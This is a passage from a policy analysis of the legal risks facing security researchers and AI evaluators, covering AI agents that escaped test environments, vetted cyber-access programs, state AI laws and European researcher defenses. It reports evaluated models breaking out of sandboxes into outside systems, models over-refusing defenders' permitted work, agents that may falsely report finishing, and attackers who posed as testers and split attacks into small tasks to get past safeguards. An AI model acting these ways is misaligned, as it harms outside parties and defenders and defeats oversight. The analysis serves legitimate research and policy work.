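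"Designed" could refer to the evaluator's intent or to the quality of its plan. Anthropic meets the condition on the first reading, because it meant the tests to be closed and believed they were. It would have more difficulty on the second, since it concedes in its own account that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have revealed the problem earlier.

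The first reading is more natural in a rule about good faith. The second would require prosecutors to grade an evaluator's engineering, and would exclude the honest mistakes that make researchers want protection. But evaluators still need some way to prove their intentions. One that never checked whether its environment was closed can show a prosecutor little except its word, and one that repeats a mistake described in public reports since July would look careless on any reading. OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off some of the safeguards that normally restrict their models. That was a legitimate way to measure the models' full ability, but it made isolating the test environment more important.

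The wording may make little practical difference to most evaluators, who already struggle to show that they accessed a computer "solely" to test or fix its security. It matters more in job B, because HackerOne's safe harbor uses the same definition. If a bounty hunter's badly configured agent crashes a company's database, the company must decide whether the test was designed to avoid harm. Having just been harmed, it has a strong incentive to prefer the stricter reading. A hunter who limited the agent's speed and targets beforehand will find it much easier to persuade the company that the test met the definition.

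### Who should answer for the damage

Few people think that AI companies should escape responsibility altogether. They disagree about whether existing law can provide it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", and objected to their asking for legal shields instead. Uren agreed, and saw the incidents as foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented, which is close to a definition of negligence.

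In a negligence suit, the victim would have to prove that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused its loss, but would not have to prove intent. The victim would have plenty of evidence on the standard of care. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, conclude from the published investigations that well-established practices, such as stronger isolation and monitoring, could have prevented the Hugging Face breach or reduced its effects. Anthropic's list of missed precautions would be equally useful to a plaintiff.

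Loss is the harder part of a negligence claim to establish. A company in Hugging Face's position mostly pays for investigators, new credentials and staff time, and courts in many states don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. A plaintiff whose data the agent destroyed could argue that it lost property. A victim also can't easily sue under the CFAA's civil provision instead, because that provision requires a violation of the act and expressly bars suits over negligent software design.

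Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson thought the Federal Trade Commission could also use consumer protection law, treating an agent's break-in as an unfair or deceptive practice by the company that ran it. The commission has long used its power over unfair practices against companies that protect customers' data badly. It would need to show substantial injury to consumers, which may be difficult when an agent mainly disrupts another business. For a first offense, it can usually obtain an order requiring the company to change its conduct, but not a fine. Such an order could still be useful because it would let the commission supervise the company's testing for years without accusing anyone of a crime.

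Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to legislate because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Bailey, however, told Johnson it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to apply to every technology in the same way.

Defenders have a strong interest in how Congress would do it. The simplest amendment would make careless access a crime. That would cover the tester in job B whose agent strays onto a supplier's server, and it might also cover someone who mistypes an address in an ordinary scan. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues would have Congress legislate only where a gap in existing law lets AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. That seems the better approach. A company that runs powerful agents without proper safeguards should pay for the resulting harm, and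 money can compensate most victims of a short intrusion. Criminal liability for carelessness would frighten small testing firms more than large AI companies, which can afford lawyers.

To defeat a negligence suit, an evaluator will have to show what precautions others in the field take, but standards for testing agents are still changing quickly. A university group that used a sensible setup in 2025 might look reckless a year later, though its lawyers can now cite the published reports to show which precautions it copied.

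### Investigations and lawsuits so far

No charge or lawsuit over the evaluation incidents appears to have become public by early December 2026. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time that it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's support, but they would be reluctant to call an unwilling witness.

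The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether the victims had good claims. Many technology companies depend on OpenAI or Anthropic as customers, suppliers or partners, and the affected organizations in Anthropic's report remain unnamed. A company that sued would also have to describe in public how an AI model got past its defenses with what Anthropic called "basic techniques".

Outside investigators have done most of the fact-finding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own report on why OpenAI's models behaved as they did. Anthropic arranged for METR to review its incidents with access to all the transcripts. These reviews help other evaluators, but METR needed each company's permission to investigate and can't order a company to compensate anyone.

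### How the incidents narrowed outside testing

The most immediate consequence for job C came from AI companies. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to the September 6 issue of *Policy Pulse*. It also paused its own cyber tests and some of its riskier training.

Anthropic now requires outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment with no internet access by default. It has also added a classifier to block an agent's escape attempts before they take effect. OpenAI says it is building more isolated environments and restricting internet access in its own research.

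These are reasonable precautions, and the harm from a single serious breach would far outweigh the burden of most of them. But they favor large evaluators. A government institute can build and monitor a hardened environment, while a small nonprofit or university group may have to rent one or give up the work. Closed environments also make some measurements less accurate, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

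The pause came at a bad time, because in early September OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, the first model to reach that level. *Policy Pulse* complained that outside evaluation had narrowed in the same week that the models became more dangerous. The government could not easily fill the gap, because its plan for testing models before release is voluntary. The White House finalized that framework in early August without publishing it, but press reports described a 30-day window for early access that leaves out open-weight models.

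None of the safe harbors for AI research would have prevented the pause, because they only protect people from punishment for testing a model they can already use, and evaluators have no right to an unreleased one. Evaluators can still study open-weight models on their own computers without a company's approval. But no AI company then supplies the test environment or watches the logs, so if an agent gets out, the evaluator alone will have to explain the steps taken to keep the test closed.

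## Vetted access to AI models for security work, and state AI laws

AI companies train their public models to refuse much of the work in jobs A and B, and screen out more of it with filters. A defender who wants fewer refusals can apply to the company, prove who they are and describe their work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run vetted access programs, which differ in whom they admit and what they unlock. Four states have passed laws that require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Those laws may give developers another reason to refuse.

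### Why a filter cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker

A request to scan a company's private code for common flaws could come from an employee who wants to fix them or a thief who stole the code. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example and reports that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that differed only in its introduction. It proposes that developers judge the content of a request: how much it would add to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often honest users ask for it, and how difficult the task is. That would make refusals more consistent, but a defender and an attacker who asked for the same exploit would still get the same answer.

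Attackers also pose as defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company linked to the Chinese state, that used the programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of the model. The model did 80–90% of the hands-on work, mostly with open-source tools that professional testers also use.

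Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 because the activity went on for a long time, then spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. This suggests that a provider can learn more by watching an account over time than by reading one prompt, which helps explain why access programs require record-keeping. But a testing firm that attacks several clients at once would produce a similar pattern.

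Identity checks also have limits, because some attackers have backgrounds that would make them look like security researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into. It also describes a group that included two computing undergraduates at a Chinese university, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another.

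Other criminals stole customers' API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so that their attacks seemed to come from the keys' owners. One of them attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attempt failed, but the same criminal had built software that got past identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces. Vetted accounts have fewer safeguards, which makes them an obvious target for such criminals.

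### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender doing permitted work. The prompts went to three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals and counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

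The models refused most often when students asked for help securing a system's settings (43.8%) or analyzing malware (34.3%). They never refused to help with logs. The wording of a prompt also mattered:

| What the prompt contained | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
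| A sign of authorization, in prompts with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

So students who mentioned their authorization were refused more often. When the researchers had a model rewrite such prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate the claim with jailbreaking because people who try to jailbreak them make it so often. That explanation is plausible, since the 2025 attackers claimed authorization too, but the study doesn't test it.

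Avoiding particular words may not do much to prevent refusals. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from attack vocabulary and signs of authorization alone, and it scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained the phrase "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well include. In a check of 200 answers, it flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35%. The list of authorization signs included the word "defender", so a question about Microsoft's Defender antivirus could have counted as a claim of authorization. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it compares the same tasks, although some refused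 prompts might have succeeded on a second try unchanged.

Refusals cause more trouble for agents than for people. A person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, but an agent that cannot get past a refusal may leave a system exposed and still report that it has finished. Campbell and colleagues note that people who set up such agents usually state in the instructions that the agent is authorized, which could make refusals more likely.

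The measurements for newer models come mainly from the companies that sell them. When OpenAI expanded its access program in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining greater control of a computer:

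| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows barely differ because Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests, but the model's training still leads it to refuse the most sensitive ones. OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to change those refusals.

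The test covers the kind of offensive work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show that Blue users are refused 98% of the time overall. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for malware analysis or incident response, the everyday jobs it recommends Blue for. The test also measures whether a model responds to a request, not whether the requester has permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password protection and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. That program could be used by a red teamer imitating password-stealing malware or by a criminal carrying out a real attack.

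### Who gets access and what it unlocks

OpenAI has published rules for its program in its Daybreak help pages, Google DeepMind in *Fairwind Program*, and Anthropic in its guide to its Cyber Verification Program.

| Access | Who can apply | Main checks | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity, intended use and legal attestations | Malware analysis, incident response, reviewing code and testing patches |
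| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprise organizations | As for Blue, with separate approval | Security testing, exploit validation and advanced research |
| Google, Fairwind | Organizations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms | Background check on the organization's security history and ethical record | Finding and fixing flaws, authorized attack simulation and malware analysis |
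| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, and account security | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Proof of offensive security work, plus stricter security controls | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test critical systems | In-depth review with the US government | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

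Daybreak Blue mostly gives independent researchers fewer refusals on older models. At the end of November 2026, an individual with Blue approval still faced standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best general model. OpenAI lifts those safeguards only for organizations with Red approval, and individuals cannot apply for Red. Even Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialist model.

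Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the organizations added in June included power, water and healthcare companies. In October, Anthropic introduced the three tiers in the table and began moving Glasswing members into the highest one without a new review for current models.

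Anthropic now has one advantage over OpenAI for individuals, which is that every Anthropic tier includes its latest Mythos models. A bounty hunter can get Defense Access with a passport and a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But exploit development requires Red Team Access, which only organizations can get.

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one public proof of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE or a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. *Policy Pulse* complained in August that access to these models depends on identity checks and legal attestations rather than skill, dividing researchers "by institutional form rather than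 ability". Anthropic does consider skill, but the complaint about institutions is still fair, because a CVE credit that qualifies a firm does not help an individual qualify.

Google is the most selective about who gets access first. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported that the program had more than 650 partners at its launch in September. These partners can use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

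### Whether approval covers work for clients

The tester in job B needs separate approvals from Anthropic for the Red Team tier and for serving clients. Most testing firms would apply for the second as a "managed service". The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may receive only finished work, such as a report. A company officer must sign off on a separate application for each service.

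OpenAI's rules are less clear. They restrict Daybreak to internal use and bar customers from using it through an approved firm, but let approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. These terms seem to allow a tester to run the model personally and give the client a report. A firm whose business depends on that reading should ask OpenAI to confirm it.

### What the companies record, and how to challenge a refusal

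Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers so it can look for misuse. By default, its staff may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models can avoid this, and the company plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts, and approval doesn't include zero data retention. Google DeepMind requires participating organizations to track their employees' access and use.

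The analyst in job A should check these retention rules against any client confidentiality agreement before enabling access, because the provider may keep any client data in an uploaded malware sample.

Approved users can still have requests refused. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion, and acknowledges that its filters may still block permitted work. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep standard safeguards in place for many business accounts until an administrator turns on the reduced ones.

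If a clearly defensive request still fails, OpenAI tells users to send customer support the error message, the time and a redacted description of the task. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of its rules, offered a report and appeal form and said Anthropic would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake. The current rules let rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Google says only that it will respond to eligible partners as soon as it can. None of these routes includes an independent reviewer, which Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 for people who test AI models.

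Better evidence won't help every applicant, because Anthropic also considers a firm's country and clients, which are hard to change. It considers whether a government could force the firm to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### What approval does not protect against

A provider's approval doesn't bind the owner of a target computer, who can still sue over a crashed server. OpenAI says Daybreak doesn't authorize activity on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test.

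Approval can add a consequence when a test goes wrong. Daybreak users must accept an OpenAI policy against "cyber abuse", which includes compromising a system "in excess of granted authorization". Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors consider whether a defendant knew the facts that made access unauthorized, but OpenAI's definition has no such condition. If an agent strays from a client's network and compromises a cloud supplier's server, the tester may therefore lose the account even if no prosecutor would bring a case.

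The application and the stored prompts could also become evidence. A tester who certified that all their work was authorized, but never checked who owned the servers, would have trouble explaining this to a court. The same records could help show that a tester who did check acted in good faith. OpenAI advises users to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits with the agent's permission settings.

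Vetted access also does not replace a safe harbor for testing the model itself, because approval to use a model for malware analysis does not include permission to attack its safeguards.

### Whether private companies should decide who gets access

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model toward an attack. A user who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic has therefore made the model available through tools with narrow uses. For example, customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit.

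Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities, not a hacking operation. The others involved less powerful Claude models. The evidence is limited because Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and few people had access to Mythos. Fable was widely available with most cyber work blocked, so its record supports filtering requests more than vetting people.

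In their April essay, which Schneier on Security reposted from The Globe and Mail, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued against private gatekeeping on the grounds that fifty companies cannot replace the knowledge spread across the whole research community. They expected Mythos to be weakest on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls, where an attacker who knew the field could make up for gaps in the model's abilities. Defenders who know those fields would need access to keep up. Schneier and Lie called for funded access for academics and civil society groups.

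*Policy Pulse* argued in September that the vetting lists exclude "independent researchers, small VDP [vulnerability disclosure program] operators and volunteer maintainers". Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals, including open-source maintainers, so the criticism no longer applies to much defensive work. The company has also promised $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software, which could benefit volunteers who never apply for access.

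The criticism still holds for exploit development, which all three companies reserve for organizations. Independent researchers often need a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's Defense Access lets them validate a flaw, but validation can be hard to distinguish from exploit development.

The companies have this rule because an organization can provide background checks, managed devices and colleagues who might notice a stolen account, and an individual can't provide all of these. But people the companies turn away, honest or not, can still run open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. Schneier and Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Restrictions on the strongest models are therefore most useful for giving defenders a head start. Once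 anyone can download a model with a given ability, restricting access to that ability is harder to justify, because it mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

### How state laws define an AI cyberattack

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures from seven states in August. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large AI developers to take steps such as publishing a safety plan, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents. New York's law and a Massachusetts bill apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The ten measures impose no liability on researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized security work that uses an AI model.

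The measures differ in which cyberattacks a developer must plan for:

| Measure | Attacks that count | Harm required | Does the owner's permission matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan House Bill 4668, not yet law | Any that a model carries out or assists | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The wording doesn't mention it |
| California's law | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The wording doesn't mention it |
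| Connecticut's law | As in California | As in California | Yes, because a cyberattack must involve unauthorized access |

The Michigan bill covers the widest range of conduct. Its wording, "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" (Michigan Legislature, 2025), could include an attack in which a person made every decision and used a chatbot only to fix a script. But the bill concerns risks that a developer's activity "will result in" mass harm, while an Illinois General Assembly bill that follows the California formula covers risks that the activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. Michigan's bill therefore seems to require a closer connection between the developer and the damage.

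California's wording plainly excludes a test that a person directs. It is less clear about the tester in job B who leaves an agent running overnight, because nobody may be supervising the agent when it attacks. That test still falls outside the definition because it won't kill anyone or cause a billion dollars of damage.

According to Disclose.io, Connecticut's law counts access to a computer or network as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorized or goes beyond the permission given, and also damages data or a system or makes them unavailable. A test that stays within the client's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, no matter how autonomous the agent is. The protection would end if the agent moved on to a supplier's server and damaged it. The definition also seems to omit copying data while leaving the original intact, which was much of what the 2025 espionage group did.

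Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other states but points out that it is not a safe harbor. Under the definition, the developer doesn't have to plan for authorized tests as a catastrophic risk, but nothing in it stops the developer from refusing to help with one.

A companion bill in Michigan, House Bill 4667, deals with users. It would create new felonies, with mandatory prison sentences, for the criminal use, development or distribution of AI systems, according to the Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*. The center, a free-market think tank, opposes both bills. A tester who has permission for every target isn't committing a crime, but one who exceeds that permission could face a more serious charge for using AI.

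### Whether these laws will lead to more refusals

Disclose.io suspects that the state measures will lead developers to turn away more defenders. A company that must document how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the measures give it no reason to ask about authorization first. Disclose.io calls this an inference and says the laws do not require it.

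Disclose.io argues that the laws can affect ordinary security work even though their thresholds, read literally, are far too high to cover it. No normal penetration test comes close to injuring 50 people, and a developer could answer almost every request for help with one without creating a risk that the laws cover. But according to Disclose.io, developers base their safeguards on what a model could do in the worst case, not on the likely result of one request.

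That reply has some merit. The 2025 attackers showed that a large operation can consist of small requests that look harmless, so a developer can't wait for one that mentions mass casualties before acting. The billion-dollar threshold is also more likely to be met than the one for deaths. The White House estimated that NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a company to restrict help with self-spreading malware, but refusing to explain a suspicious file or check a server's settings would be much harder to justify.

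The timing doesn't support a strong version of the inference. Developers were refusing offensive requests before any of these measures existed, and the laws didn't stop companies from widening access for defenders. All four laws had passed by late August. Google then launched Fairwind in September, and Anthropic added its new tiers in October. The companies might have gone further without the laws.

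A duty to reduce risk could also encourage companies to vet users instead of refusing requests. Under a law that requires a written safety plan, a company can present identity checks and monitoring as its safeguards, then allow vetted users to do more. Any extra refusals would then mainly affect people without vetted access, including independent researchers who want help with exploits. Researchers could test this by sending the same defensive prompts from public and vetted accounts before and after a law took effect. Even then, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of a new model or filter, because developers now release new models every few weeks.

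## Statutory defenses for security researchers outside the United States

Belgium and Portugal have written a defense for security researchers into law. If a researcher there meets the conditions, a court must treat the access as lawful, even if the prosecutor disapproves of it. Britain has promised a defense, and Latvia has drafted one. A German draft lapsed before parliament could vote on it. In the United States, Congress has never added a research defense to the CFAA, and none of the state AI laws protects researchers.

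Much of this activity stems from NIS2, a 2022 European Union directive on the security of important services. It requires each member country to name a body that coordinates reports of security flaws. Its nonbinding preamble also encourages governments to address researchers' risk of prosecution, and countries have responded in very different ways.

### Belgium's conditions

Belgium's exemption took effect in February 2023. Parliament moved it into the country's NIS2 law in 2024 and added deadlines. It lets people look for flaws in someone else's system without the owner's permission. They do not commit hacking, computer sabotage or certain related crimes if they meet these conditions:

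- They act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm.
- They do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw and report it.
- They send a short notice to the system's owner and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, within 24 hours of discovering a possible flaw. A full report must follow within 72 hours of the discovery.
- They do not publish anything about the flaw without the Centre's agreement.
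- They get a written agreement before testing certain sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services and the armed forces.

The reporting deadlines are a large part of how these defenses distinguish researchers from criminals, because an intruder who plans to sell stolen data does not want to report the intrusion to the victim and the government the next day.

Belgium's limit on publication is a heavier burden on researchers. Kevin Finisterre published his account of DJI's exposed servers after his talks with the company broke down. In Belgium, he would have needed consent from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, which can block publication even though a company that ignores a report cannot.

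### Portugal's longer list

Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law through a December 2025 decree that took effect in April 2026. The exemption covers illegal access and illegal interception, and its conditions are stricter than Belgium's.

The researcher's only aim must be to find flaws that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal professional pay. That wording protects a salaried researcher, but it is less clear whether it protects a freelancer who tests a company's systems uninvited and hopes for a reward. The researcher must immediately report any flaws to the system's owner, anyone responsible for personal data on the system, and the national cybersecurity center.

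The test must go no further than necessary to detect the flaw, and it must not interrupt the service, change or delete data, or cause other harm. The decree bans some techniques outright, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and installing malware. Researchers must also obey data protection law, keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

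If the owner consents to a test, the access isn't punishable, but the tester must still report any flaws to the national center. A hired tester should therefore make sure the client's confidentiality clause allows that reporting.

### Germany's lapsed draft

In January 2024, when Germany had no statutory defense for security researchers, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for unauthorized access. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a readable password in a program made by the company Modern Solution. He used it to open a database, which turned out to hold the details of about 700,000 shoppers, and reported the problem to the company. An appeals court upheld the conviction that November.

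The same month, the Justice Ministry published a draft amendment to the hacking offense. Access would not have counted as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the BSI, the federal information security office. The access also had to be necessary to establish that the flaw existed. The programmer's case would probably have depended on that condition, because Modern Solution could have argued that finding the password was enough to prove the flaw.

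The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft lapsed with it. The coalition that took office in May 2025 promised legal certainty for security research and measures to prevent abuse, but its agreement did not specify any conditions.

A separate German proposal could make researchers less willing to report flaws. In July 2026, the Interior Ministry drafted a reform under which the BSI would pass flaws, including ones unknown to the software's maker, to the BND, the foreign intelligence service. *Policy Pulse* warned that people report to the BSI because it is a defensive agency and might stop if it gave flaws to spies. Under the 2024 draft, a researcher could have avoided the BSI by telling the manufacturer instead. Belgium and Portugal require a report to the national authority, so researchers there could not avoid a similar arrangement this way.

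### Latvia's test of what happened to the system

On July 29, 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on a proposed defense for people who test essential services, other important services and critical computer infrastructure. Under the draft, a researcher could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". The researcher's actions would have to be necessary to identify, verify and report the flaw, and could not put a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, its data or its continued operation.

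The ministry invited comments from "good-faith security researchers", but the rule does not mention good faith or intent. An explanatory note published with the draft places responsibility on researchers, who must not act unless they are certain the action is safe. It says any doubt "should be construed in favour of the subject's interests", where the subject is the organization being tested. The note also forbids using a flaw to check how much damage it could do.

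Suppose a researcher notices that a Latvian hospital's booking server appears to run software with a known flaw. They install the same software at home and write a single request that reveals whether a server has the flaw without opening any records. It works safely on every version they try. They send it to the hospital once, at three in the morning. The request crashes the server because of an old add-on that no outsider could have known about, and patients can't book appointments for two hours. The researcher phones the hospital immediately and sends a full report the same morning.

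This researcher would probably lose the Latvian defense because the request interrupted the server's operation. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "endanger" refers to the risk at the time of the test, and that a request which had worked safely many times did not endanger anything. Under the explanatory note, however, doubts should be resolved against that reading. Someone who sent fifty untested requests to a sturdier server and broke nothing would have a better claim to protection.

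The outcome would differ in the United States, where prosecutors following the Justice Department's 2022 policy consider whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm, as this researcher clearly did.

| Text | Status | May the researcher confirm the flaw? | Would the accidental crash end the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force since 2023 | Yes, as far as necessary | Probably not, if the request was proportionate |
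| Portugal | In force since April 2026 | Only as far as needed to detect it | Probably, because the test must not interrupt the service |
| Germany, 2024 draft | Lapsed | Yes, as far as necessary | Probably not, if the researcher meant to report the flaw |
| Latvia, 2026 draft | Proposed | Yes, but not by testing its impact | Probably |

Like Latvia, Portugal judges researchers by results. It also considers their purpose, but it prohibits them from causing disruption, so the hospital researcher would meet only the purpose requirement.

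There is a case for making a researcher's legal protection depend on whether the test causes harm. Anyone can claim good intentions, and such claims are hard to disprove. A hospital whose system crashes during a test did not ask for the test and has to deal with the angry patients. Researchers who would lose their protection after a crash also have a strong reason to be careful or to ask first. But these are better arguments for making researchers pay for the damage than for making them criminals. Lawmakers could keep the system owner's right to sue and let the criminal defense depend on how carefully the researcher worked. *Policy Pulse* suggested a compromise that would add a condition about intent to the draft and treat harm as evidence against the researcher, who could try to rebut it.

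Even a careful researcher who broke nothing could not fully rely on the draft. According to the explanatory note, access within the rules would not be "arbitrary access" under Latvia's criminal code, but the draft leaves the code unchanged, and a prosecutor or judge could disagree with the note. Latvian researchers have recent reason to worry, because on June 29 police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at the state forestry company. The draft covers people who look for flaws, so it may not help someone who studies a breach that has already happened.

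The draft does have two features that researchers elsewhere would like. An organization that received a report would have to notify the national authority and fix the flaw. According to the explanatory note, organizations also couldn't use program terms to narrow researchers' statutory rights, as they can with an ordinary bug bounty. The consultation closed on August 28.

### Britain's promise of a defense

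Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defense for security research. CyberUp, a coalition of security companies and other supporters, has campaigned for one since 2020. In November 2020, it found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to a Computer Weekly timeline.

Politicians have often supported the idea before they had the power to enact it, but not afterward. Labour proposed changing the Computer Misuse Act while it was in opposition, and Patrick Vallance, then a government adviser, recommended a public-interest defense in a 2023 review. By January 2025 Vallance was a minister in the new Labour government, and he asked Lord Holmes to withdraw an amendment that would have created one. Holmes agreed, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign responds to withdrawal of amendment to update Computer Misuse Act*.

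The government changed its position on December 3, 2025, when Security Minister Dan Jarvis announced work on a legal change to protect researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* page. Since then, supporters have tried to add a defense, or at least a review, to whatever bill was available.

A defense was proposed as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. When it came back to the House of Lords in March 2026, one speaker warned against giving people with "malevolent intent" a way to escape punishment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Cameron of Lochiel, for the Conservative opposition, accepted that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 needed updating.

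Another attempt involved the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which places new security duties on essential services. In February, a Commons committee debated two clauses that would have required ministers to review the Computer Misuse Act within a year. The Conservative member Ben Spencer wanted the review to consider whether a statutory defense was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The sponsors withdrew both clauses after the minister gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

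Members of the Lords from several parties then revived the idea as Amendment 164. It would only require a report, within 12 months, on whether researchers, testers and threat-intelligence workers need a defense and how other countries handle the question. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Lords committee had not reached the amendment by September 3 and had only one sitting left, on September 9. The bill was due for a major vote on November 24 (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

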